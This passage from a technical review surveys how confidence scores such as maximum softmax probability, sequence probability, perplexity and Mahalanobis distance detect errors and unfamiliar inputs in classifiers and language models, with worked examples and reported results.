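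But a score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity usually correlates with the right one. The average FPR95 of 66.5% means that the detector catches 33.5% of unfamiliar inputs while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. In the earlier example with 100 unfamiliar inputs among 10,000, it would raise about 34 correct alarms along with the 495 false ones, while flagging the same share at random would catch about 5 unfamiliar inputs. The detector may be worthwhile if flagged inputs only go to a person for a second look, but it isn't adequate if a missed input could cause an accident.

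Li and colleagues propose the alternative of estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That probability depends on $P_{\text{out}}$, which developers usually don't know. They can supply examples of unfamiliar inputs, but the experiment with hamsters and cups showed how poorly these may generalise. Otherwise they must assume something about how unfamiliar inputs differ, as they implicitly do when they use the MSP. Part of the objection therefore applies to any detector built without knowledge of the inputs it will receive.

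This evidence is a stronger argument against relying on the classifier alone. In the study of single-domain datasets, the pretrained filter almost eliminated failures on images from other domains because it used features that the classifier had never learned. On its own, it was worse than the MSP at recognising held-out classes from the same domain, with an average FPR95 of 80% compared with 62% for a ResNet-50. Anthony and Kamnitsas likewise applied Mahalanobis distance first and the MSP second. The predictions that passed both filters were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on a ruler or annotation, but the system rejected more images than either filter alone.

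## What replaces the maximum softmax probability when the output is a sequence?

A language model's answer has a separate maximum softmax probability (MSP) for each token, but a user deciding whether to trust the answer needs one score for the whole answer.

### Every possible answer as a class

The closest counterpart of the MSP treats each complete answer as a class. "Paris" is one class and "The capital is Paris" is another. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities:

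$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The counterpart of the MSP is the largest of these values, $\max_y p(y \mid x)$. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) explicitly draw this analogy with Hendrycks and Gimpel's score in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. They call the new score maximum sequence probability and also abbreviate it "MSP", so the abbreviation can mean either score in the literature.

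The analogy only works if the probabilities of all the classes add up to one, so the product has to include the probability of the end token, a special token that closes the answer. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) give an example in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*. Asked where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are, a model starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The complete answer "vatican" has a probability of 0.48, "vatican city" has 0.32, and all other answers share the remaining 0.20. Without the end token, "vatican" would get 0.8, which is the total probability of all answers that start with "vatican", including "vatican city". The classes would then overlap, and their probabilities would add up to 1.32.

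With the classes defined this way, Chow's rule applies unchanged. The system shows the most probable answer if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. This is still provably optimal as long as the probabilities are accurate and exactly one string counts as correct, but both conditions are much harder to meet for text than for image labels.

The number of classes is also a problem. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. No one can compute all their probabilities and pick the largest, so developers use shortcuts.

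*Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token at each step. Each chosen token's probability is then the MSP of that step, so the probability of a greedy answer is the product of its MSPs. In the Vatican example, this gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is the maximum. But greedy decoding can miss the maximum. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "It" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "It". Greedy decoding returns an answer with probability 0.18 and misses one with probability 0.36. *Beam search* keeps several partial answers at each step instead of one. Keeping two would find the better answer here, though beam search can still miss the maximum in longer outputs.

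Many systems sample tokens at random instead of searching for the most probable reply. The probability of the reply is then the probability of that sample, and a different reply may be more probable. A classifier's MSP, by contrast, is always the probability of the label it returns.

### When the most probable output is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne studied what happens when the search does find the maximum. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Their exact search method therefore abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. The method was too slow for practical use, but it found the most probable translation of each of the 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set.

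For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting of the end token alone. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, had a BLEU score of 2.1, where BLEU measures overlap with human translations. Greedy decoding and beam search translated well only because they often missed the most probable translation. Greedy decoding missed it 73.6% of the time and scored 29.3, while beam search with ten partial translations missed it 57.7% of the time and scored 30.3.

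Short outputs have an advantage because their probability is the product of fewer token probabilities. A 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of 0.0008. An empty translation is more probable than that if the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the first step. The problem was worst for long inputs, and the most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens. Forbidding very short outputs didn't solve it, because the search then tended to return translations only slightly longer than the minimum.

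This finding comes from translation systems of the 2010s and doesn't establish that current language models prefer empty answers. The share of empty translations fell to 25.8% even for the largest system tested. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a milder form of the problem in practice. Translation quality peaked at a beam size of ten, and wider searches produced translations that were too short.

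But the finding shows that the formal counterpart of the MSP can be the probability of an output no one would want. So in practice, "sequence probability" nearly always means the probability of the output the system produced.

### Dividing by length

A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the output gets longer, even if the model is equally sure of every token. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer has 0.006. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first and reject the second only because they differ in length.

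The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities instead of adding them:

$$\log \bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 for both answers. Perplexity is $1/\bar{p}$, or about 1.05, so low perplexity means high confidence.

Papers on language models usually credit this normalisation to Malinin and Gales, who studied uncertainty over whole sequences in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2021). Their main quantity, as later papers describe it, was the entropy of the distribution over outputs, which is high when a model could produce many different outputs for the same input:

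$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x).$$

Since this sum can't be computed exactly, they estimated it by sampling several outputs from the model and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Entropy also grows with length, because each additional uncertain token adds to it. If every token adds 0.2, the entropy is 2 for ten tokens and 20 for a hundred. The length-normalised version divides each sampled output's negative log-probability by its number of tokens before averaging across outputs.

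The drawback is that normalised scores are no longer probabilities. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues object that they need not add up to one, as the Vatican example shows. Counting the end token, "vatican" has two tokens and a normalised score of $\sqrt{0.48} = 0.69$. "Vatican city" has three tokens and a score of $\sqrt[3]{0.32} = 0.68$. These two scores alone add up to 1.37, and they are nearly equal even though "vatican" is 50% more probable than "vatican city".

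Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues sampled answers from a 40-billion-parameter model, added up the probabilities of the distinct answers, and used one minus the total as the uncertainty score. This score detected wrong answers to trivia questions about as well as an entropy estimate when they used true probabilities that included the end token. When they used normalised scores and left out the end token, it was the worst method tested, and it got much worse as they drew more samples. Because they changed normalisation and the end token together, the effect of normalisation alone can't be determined from this experiment.

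The objection has less force for ranking answers, which doesn't require true probabilities. But normalisation loses the theoretical support of Chow's rule, which requires a probability of error, because a geometric mean of 0.95 is not the probability of any event. Stahlberg and Byrne likewise call length normalisation heuristic because it has no probabilistic justification. On the part of their test set where they could run exact search with normalisation, the translations were no longer too short, but BLEU was 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

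Rescaling the scores doesn't restore their meaning either. Hobelsberger and colleagues convert log-probabilities to a scale from 0 to 1, with the most confident answer in the test set at one end and a very unconfident one at the other. The same answer would therefore get a different "confidence" in a different test set.

### Which answers should go to a larger model?

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, tested these two scores in cascades, where a small model answers first and a rule decides whether to keep its answer or pass the input to a larger, more expensive model. With classifiers, the usual rule is Chow's rule, which passes on inputs with a low MSP. The paper extended this rule to text using either the sum of the token log-probabilities, which ranks outputs exactly as sequence probability does, or their average.

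On French-to-English translation, the sum passed on mostly long outputs. This was partly right, because the small model's longest translations often got stuck repeating a phrase, but the sum passed on more long outputs than an ideal rule would have. The average over-corrected and passed on too many short ones.

The over-correction likely occurs because the model assigned lower probabilities to its early tokens than to its later ones. Suppose the first five tokens of every output have a probability of 0.7 and all later ones have 0.95. A 5-token output then has a geometric mean of 0.70, while a 50-token output has 0.92, only because it includes 45 of the higher-probability tokens.

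Gupta and colleagues also tried *quantiles* of the token probabilities. The 0 quantile is the lowest token probability in the output, and the 0.8 quantile is the value that 80% of the token probabilities fall below. The table gives results for a cascade of two FLAN-T5 models, where the first passes some inputs on to the second. Output quality is plotted against the share of inputs passed on, and each figure is the change in the area under that curve compared with passing inputs on at random. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, and the model writes the label as text.

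| Task | Sum | Average | Lowest token | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| Questions in Swahili (TyDiQA) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

No fixed score is reliable across tasks. The sum, for example, is the best choice for Swahili questions but worse than chance for English trivia. The learned rule was the most consistent. It is a small network that takes the quantiles, the sum and the average as inputs, and it needs training examples that show when the larger model does better.

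That requirement also limits how much the table can show about error detection. The best inputs to pass on are those that the larger model would answer better. If both models get a hard trivia question wrong, passing it on gains nothing, so a score can detect the small model's errors well and still do badly here.

*Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) compared six ways of combining token scores and came to a different conclusion. The plain average worked best for both classification and generation, with the 0.4 quantile close behind. The paper's small model, trained for use in a cascade, handled many tasks at once, which may explain the difference. If some tasks need one-word answers and others need whole sentences, the sum mainly sorts the inputs by task.

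### One wrong token in a long answer

An average over token probabilities can hide a single improbable token that makes the answer wrong. Suppose an answer has 99 tokens with probability 0.99 and one token, a wrong date, with probability 0.05. Its geometric mean is 0.961, which is higher than the 0.95 of an answer with 100 correct tokens at 0.95 each. A detector that uses this average would therefore give the answer with the wrong date a higher confidence score.

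Removing the length normalisation doesn't help. The answer with the wrong date still has the higher sequence probability, 0.018 compared with 0.006 for the sound one. When two outputs have the same length, the sum and the average of their token log-probabilities always rank them the same way, because the sum is the average multiplied by that length.

Gupta and colleagues describe why this happens in ordinary text. A model can be rightly confident about articles and other grammatical words, which have little bearing on whether the answer is true, but unsure of the few tokens that name a person or a place. The lowest token probability, $\min_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, comes from one of those uncertain tokens. It ranks the two answers correctly, with scores of 0.05 and 0.95.

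The minimum token probability may be low because of a harmless choice of words, and a long output has more chances to contain one. If each token's probability independently has a 1% chance of falling below 0.3, the minimum is below 0.3 in about 10% of 10-token outputs and 63% of 100-token outputs. The score also ignores every token except the least probable one, so an answer with one doubtful name can score the same as an answer with ten.

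*Mean token entropy* uses the whole softmax at each step rather than just the probability of the chosen token. If $V$ is the vocabulary, it is

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \log p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \Big).$$

Entropy can distinguish two steps where the chosen token has the same probability. If the chosen token has probability 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 2.65. However, the entropy of a step doesn't depend on which token the system picked. If a model gives the right year 0.98 and a wrong one 0.02, the entropy is 0.10 whichever year a random draw selects, while the probability of the chosen token would be only 0.02 if the draw selected the wrong year. Averaging entropy over the sequence can also hide one very uncertain step among many steps with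 low entropy.

The table shows three of the scores for made-up answers. In the last two rows, the model gives every token except the first a probability of 1.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 tokens at 0.95 | 0.006 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 99 tokens at 0.99, one wrong fact at 0.05 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
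| 10 tokens, 96% sure of the meaning, four equally likely phrasings | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.24 |
| 10 tokens, 50% sure of the meaning, one phrasing | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.50 |

### Several ways to say the same thing

All three scores rank the last two rows in the wrong order. The model assigns a probability of 0.96 to a single meaning in one case and 0.50 in the other, but the 0.96 is split among four phrasings with 0.24 each. Similar dog breeds split an image classifier's probability in much the same way, but each breed is a separate label that can be right or wrong. Two phrasings of the same fact are both right, so a score that treats every string as its own class counts a difference in wording as uncertainty.

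Sampling more outputs doesn't by itself remove the effect of different phrasings, because the entropy over strings is also higher when a model can phrase one fact in four ways. Some methods therefore group outputs by meaning before adding up their probabilities.

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, tried to avoid the problem without comparing meanings. They used beam search to find the 100 most probable outputs and examined how probability was spread over them. One of their scores divides the probability of the best output by that of an output further down the list. The reasoning is that a confident model should assign much higher probability to good outputs than to mediocre ones, however many good ones there are.

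Suppose the remaining probability in the last two rows of the table is spread evenly over the other outputs in the list. For the model with four phrasings, the top output has probability 0.24 and the hundredth has 0.0004, a ratio of about 580. For the model with a single phrasing, the values are 0.50 and 0.005, a ratio of about 100. The ratio is higher for the model with four phrasings, as it should be.

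Their other score is the sum of the squares of the rescaled probabilities. Squaring without rescaling doesn't fix the example, because the four phrasings give 0.23 and the single one gives at least 0.25.

Flores and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each score and output quality, where 1 means that both rank the outputs in the same order. On Russian-to-English translation with BART, the ratio reached 0.77 and the squares 0.78, compared with 0.53 for the average token probability. On German-to-English translation with Flan-T5, they reached only 0.21 and 0.19, below the 0.37 for the average token probability. At least one of the new scores beat all the earlier ones on six of nine datasets with BART and four of nine with Flan-T5. The shape of the distribution can therefore help, but not reliably, and the method needs a search for 100 outputs to rate one.

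### The case for the single most probable output

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that plain sequence probability is a principled measure and that other researchers have wrongly treated it as a rough heuristic or left it out of comparisons.

Their argument starts from *proper scoring rules*, which penalise a probabilistic forecast according to what then happens. A rule is proper if no forecast has a lower average penalty than the true probabilities. To turn such a rule into a measure of uncertainty, draw an output from the model, penalise the model's own forecast for it, and average over all possible draws. The result depends on the rule:

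- Under the *logarithmic* rule, the penalty is $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the output drawn. Its average is the entropy that Malinin and Gales estimated, which requires many samples.
- Under the *zero-one* rule, the penalty is 0 if the draw is the most probable output $y^*$ and 1 otherwise. Its average is $1 - p(y^* \mid x)$, which depends on only one output.

In the Vatican example, the zero-one uncertainty is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, the chance that a random draw is anything other than "vatican". Aichberger and colleagues approximate $y^*$ by greedy decoding and use the negative log-probability of the decoded sequence as the score, which they call G-NLL.

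The derivation gives sequence probability the same theoretical justification as entropy, but it doesn't show that one is better than the other, since both scoring rules are proper. The full measure also has a second term for uncertainty about whether the model's weights are right. Aichberger and colleagues drop this term, as most earlier work does, because it would require averaging over all plausible models. The remaining term measures only the randomness in a given model's output, so it is near zero when the model has learned a falsehood and always repeats it.

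They also argue that the maximum is easier to estimate than the entropy, and they derive a sufficient number of samples for each. The number for the maximum depends on how often the model produces outputs nearly as probable as the most probable one. The number for the entropy depends on the full range of log-probabilities, which can be very wide. Both numbers are upper bounds on the samples needed, so comparing them suggests but doesn't prove that the maximum is easier to estimate.

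In a simulation with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token outputs, greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates varied widely. But all the outputs had the same length, so the simulation couldn't show the preference for short outputs that Stahlberg and Byrne found.

### Results on question answering

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia questions, questions typed into Google and elementary maths problems. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones averaged 72.1% over all settings, compared with 70.7% for the best sampling-based method, which draws ten answers and groups them by meaning, and 67.7% for plain entropy. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer style and grading method.

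The table shows results averaged over the six models. Word overlap counts an answer as right if it shares enough words with the reference answer. The other method uses a large language model to grade the answer.

| Answers and grading | Sequence probability (G-NLL) | Same, length-normalised | Ten samples grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Short phrases, model as judge | 72% | 71% | 71% |
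| Full sentences, model as judge | 62% | 55% | 61% |

Sequence probability does well on short phrases, where nearly every token is part of the fact. It does little better than chance on full sentences, as the problem of wording would suggest. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't take meaning into account.

If the theory is right, finding a more probable output should improve the score, but it did not do so reliably. In one test on trivia questions, the score worked much better with greedy answers than with randomly drawn ones, and slightly better still with beam search. But when the main experiment was repeated with a beam of five, the average for full sentences fell from 62% to 57%. The sampling method also fell, from 61% to 58%, so part of the drop probably came from changes in the answers themselves.

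Length normalisation made the score worse for every model and answer style, especially for full-sentence answers. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the effect of the few improbable tokens that carry the information. If one token has probability 0.05 and all the others have probability 1, the sequence probability is 0.05 whatever the length, but the geometric mean is 0.74 for a 10-token answer and 0.86 for a 20-token answer.

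Answer length may also explain the gap between the two scores. Both rank any two answers of the same length in the same order, so the whole gap must come from pairs with different lengths. Unnormalised probability penalises longer answers, which helps if longer answers are more often wrong, whatever the model's confidence in each token.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives some support to this. It compared 14 scores on question answering and averaged the verdicts of several judge models to make the grading more reliable. A length-normalised entropy over meanings did best, ranking in the top three in 56.2% of cases. G-NLL did so in 37.5%, and answer length, which uses no probabilities, in 31.2%. Perplexity and the lowest token probability each did so in 12.5%. When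 the paper instead used the grading method most favourable to each score, G-NLL rose to 68.8%, so its lead in the earlier comparison may depend partly on how the answers were graded.

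## Does sequence probability detect unfamiliar inputs?

For generated text, the usual counterpart of a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a high perplexity, meaning a low sequence probability after correcting for length. If the result for classifiers carried over, a model's responses to unfamiliar documents would have higher perplexity than its responses to familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction on summarisation and translation and found that it often failed. The models tested were encoder-decoder transformers, in which an encoder turns each input token into a vector of activations and a decoder uses those vectors to write the output.

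### A summariser trained on BBC news

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pretrained summarisation model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They then gave it news from CNN and the Daily Mail, news from 38 publications (Newsroom), stories from Reddit, and two sets of casual conversations (ForumSum and SAMSum). The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each set from BBC articles. "Input" scores use the encoder's activations, and "output" scores use the decoder's.

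| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Average token probability | 34.3% | 61.6% | 87.7% | 71.5% | 82.6% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis, output | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
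| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

Perplexity detected Reddit stories and conversations fairly well, which are very different from news. It did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the summariser tended to be more confident on them than on BBC articles, which it was trained to summarise. The average token probability, which the paper calls the mean MSP, did worse than perplexity on every set. Averaging the perplexity of ten outputs, each generated with a different random set of neurons switched off, raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail only to 49.7%.

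For some CNN and Daily Mail articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." Human raters gave this summary the lowest possible score for two articles, one about a man who fled from the police by jumping into a creek and the other about a crisp shaped like a skull. Ren and colleagues describe such summaries as a common failure, but they chose these examples using a score that combines perplexity and distance, so the examples don't show how confident the model was in that sentence.

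### Distance from the training data

The other scores in the table measure how far an input or output is from the training data. To compute them, Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of all the tokens in a text, which gives one vector $z$ per text. They fitted a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to the averaged vectors of the training texts. The Mahalanobis distance is then

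$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much the training texts vary in each direction. Suppose the texts have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A text 2 units from the mean has a distance of $2^2/2^2 = 1$ in the first direction but $2^2/0.5^2 = 16$ in the second, where training texts that far from the mean are much rarer.

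The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of background text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

Suppose two articles are at distance 900 from the BBC data, but one is at distance 950 from general web text and the other at 850. Their relative distances are 900 − 950 = −50 and 900 − 850 = +50, so only the second is closer to the web text than to the BBC data. The Mahalanobis distance is a negative log density, up to a constant and a factor of two, so the relative distance ranks texts by an estimate of $P_{\text{background}}(z)/P_{\text{in}}(z)$. This is the optimal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues, with general web text in place of the unknown foreign distribution.

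The comparison between relative Mahalanobis distance and perplexity is unequal, because the relative distance uses thousands of extra web documents and perplexity uses none. The plain Mahalanobis distance uses only training text, and it still beat perplexity on every set. But it needs access to the model's activations, which many commercial systems don't provide.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the summarisation experiment without ForumSum, which its publishers had retracted. Perplexity again had an AUROC of 42% on CNN and Daily Mail, and the Mahalanobis distance on the input reached 69%, close to the earlier 65%. But the distance on the output reached only 63%, far below the earlier 94%. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues fitted the output Gaussian to human-written summaries, whereas *AP-OOD* describes fitting it to the decoder's own outputs. The evidence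 that perplexity fails on nearby news is therefore stronger than the evidence that output distances work there.

Hofmann and colleagues also criticise the averaging step. Suppose every familiar text has two token vectors, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the texts. Their method learns a set of directions $w_j$ and, for each one, gives more weight to the tokens that match it:

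$$\bar z_j = \sum_s \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_r}} \, z_s.$$

Here $z_s$ is the vector of token $s$. With $\beta = 0$, every token has the same weight, and with enough directions the score becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. In the summarisation test, the average FPR95 on the input was 4.7% for this method and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. On CNN and Daily Mail, the figures were 12.9% and 92.2%. The token vectors contained the information needed to recognise the unfamiliar articles, but neither the output probabilities nor the averaged vectors captured it well.

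### Is the translation model overconfident or right?

Ren and colleagues also trained an English-to-French translation model on WMT15, a standard collection of translated text. The model's perplexity had an AUROC between 34% and 66% on nine other test sets. Some of these low scores may not be real failures, because text from a new source isn't necessarily hard to translate. The table compares detection with translation quality on seven of the sets. BLEURT is a learned measure of quality that compares each translation with a human one. Held-out sentences from the training source had a BLEURT score of 0.674. The last column gives perplexity results from Hofmann and colleagues, who trained their own model on the same data.

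| Test set | Quality (BLEURT) | Perplexity, Ren | Relative Mahalanobis on input, Ren | Perplexity, Hofmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 | 39% | 39% | 45% |
| News, 2014 | 0.731 | 57% | 80% | 59% |
| News discussions, 2015 | 0.671 | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Medical | 0.643 | 36% | 84% | 73% |
| IT | 0.588 | 34% | 96% | 91% |
| Subtitles | 0.552 | 36% | 97% | 91% |
| Koran | 0.491 | 66% | 96% | 72% |

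The model translated legal text better than its own held-out sentences, so its lower perplexity on that text was justified. None of the scores Ren and colleagues tried flagged the legal text, which they found shared more of its words with the training data than any other set did. The model was also more confident on IT text and subtitles than on familiar text, but it translated them worse.

The two papers report sharply different results on those sets. For IT text, perplexity had an AUROC of 34% in one and 91% in the other. Its average AUROC over the eight sets in the later paper was 72%, and its average FPR95 there was better than that of every distance computed from the output except the new method.

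Hofmann and colleagues attribute perplexity's better performance on translation than on summarisation to the number of acceptable outputs. A source sentence has few acceptable translations, so perplexity should be low for familiar sentences and noticeably higher for unfamiliar ones. An article has many acceptable summaries, so perplexity is high even for familiar articles. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why perplexity did worse on translation than on most of the summarisation sets in the earlier result. Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained for 100,000 with a different optimiser, but it is unknown whether these differences caused the disagreement. Either way, perplexity can give opposite results for two models of the same kind trained on the same data.

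### Deciding which outputs to show

A user may not mind that an article comes from CNN if the summary is good. Ren and colleagues therefore studied *selective generation*, in which the system shows an output only if its predicted quality is high enough. Raters scored 100 summaries from each of four sets, and the researchers measured how well each score predicted the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The signs in the table are set so that a positive value means the score works as intended.

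| Score | BBC (XSum) | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both distances, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

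Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that perplexity correctly orders about 63% of pairs of BBC summaries by quality. For SAMSum it correctly orders 53%, which could easily be chance with only 100 summaries. Perplexity therefore predicts quality a little on familiar inputs and hardly at all on the most unfamiliar ones.

The input distance is nearly useless within three of the four sets, yet it reaches 0.336 in the last column, where all four are mixed, probably because the sets differ in average quality. On a scale where the best rating is 1, BBC summaries averaged 0.70, CNN and Daily Mail 0.62, Reddit 0.45 and SAMSum 0.38. A score that only reflects where a document came from will rank most BBC summaries above most SAMSum ones and so appear to measure quality. Such a score is still useful to a system that receives a similar mixture, but it won't help to choose between two summaries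 of Reddit stories.

Two methods combine perplexity and distance to use the strengths of both. The first adds an output's percentile ranks on the two scores and needs no examples of good and bad outputs. The second fits a linear regression to automatic quality scores for a tenth of the data. According to Ren and colleagues, perplexity reflects uncertainty from ambiguity in the data, and distance reflects uncertainty from a lack of training data.

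To measure the benefit, they removed a growing share of the outputs, starting with the lowest predicted quality, and plotted the average quality of the rest. For summaries, the area under this curve was 0.458 with perplexity, 0.474 with the output distance and 0.481 with the regression. For translations, it was 0.627 with perplexity and 0.647 with perplexity and input distance combined, slightly above the 0.644 of COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translations. These gains are modest, but the combined score removed outputs in a sensible order. It removed summaries of Reddit stories and SAMSum conversations first, and kept almost all of the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until it had removed about 30% of the total.

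### Better detection, worse translations

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with keeping good outputs. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) tested translation models on inputs in a closely related language, such as Catalan for a model trained on Spanish, or from a different domain, such as medical text. It also tested a chatbot on conversations from several dialogue collections it wasn't trained on. The table shows the average AUROCs for detecting these inputs.

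| Score | New language | New domain | New kind of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, averaged over tokens | 87% | 79% | 66% |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 78% | 73% | 65% |
| RainProof, no reference texts | 95% | 85% | 79% |
| RainProof, with reference texts | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 78% | 84% |

The averaged MSP did much better here than on the BBC summariser. RainProof's first version uses the whole softmax at each step. It measures how far the distribution over the vocabulary is from uniform, with an adjustable weight on improbable tokens, and averages this measure over the output. Its second version averages the distributions and compares the result with those of familiar texts. In the dialogue tests, settings that gave improbable tokens more weight worked better, which suggests that these tokens carry useful information that the MSP discards.

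Darrin and colleagues then used each score as a filter, with a threshold meant to remove about 20% of familiar inputs, and computed the average BLEU score of the remaining translations. Filtering by MSP lowered the average from 30.8 to 26.7 for unfamiliar inputs and from 53.7 to 52.2 for familiar ones. The drop for unfamiliar inputs came from new domains, where the average fell from 43.3 to 33.4. The model translated many of those inputs well, but the filter removed good translations and kept bad ones. Likelihood was worse than MSP at detecting unfamiliar inputs but much better as a filter. It raised the average over all inputs from 48.1 to 55.3, the largest gain of any score in the test.

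Part of the difference may come from averaging probabilities rather than their logarithms. An output with nine tokens at probability 1 and one at 0.001 has an average probability of 0.90, higher than an output with ten tokens at 0.85. The geometric mean, which likelihood uses, is 0.50 for the first output and 0.85 for the second. However, the models may also account for some of the difference, because the researchers computed the likelihood score with a model that had some additional fine-tuning.

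Darrin and colleagues warn that likelihood can also mislead on unfamiliar inputs, because its correlation with quality changed sign there. However, the sign changed for only one of their three quality measures, while the correlation weakened for the other two. Filtering by likelihood still raised the score for translations of unfamiliar inputs from 30.8 to 35.0.

### The probability of the input

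The probabilities discussed so far are those a model assigns to its output. A language model also assigns a probability to the text it reads, which seems a more direct measure of familiarity. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared this input probability with the MSP of a text classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model, as the classifier, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to predict the same training texts.

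They divide the features of a text into semantic ones, which help predict the label, and background ones, which don't. In film reviews, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. If the two kinds are independent and the background doesn't depend on the label, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\text{semantic features} \mid y)\, p(y).$$

A perfect classifier's MSP doesn't depend on the background features of a text, only on the features that determine its class. The probability of the text, $p(x)$, depends on both.

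When news stories came from categories absent in training, the MSP detected them with an AUROC of 79%, compared with 60% for input perplexity. When a classifier trained on short film reviews received reviews of businesses, the AUROC was 58% for the MSP and 99% for input perplexity. The classifier was 94% accurate on the reviews of businesses, slightly better than on film reviews, so its confidence in those predictions was reasonable.

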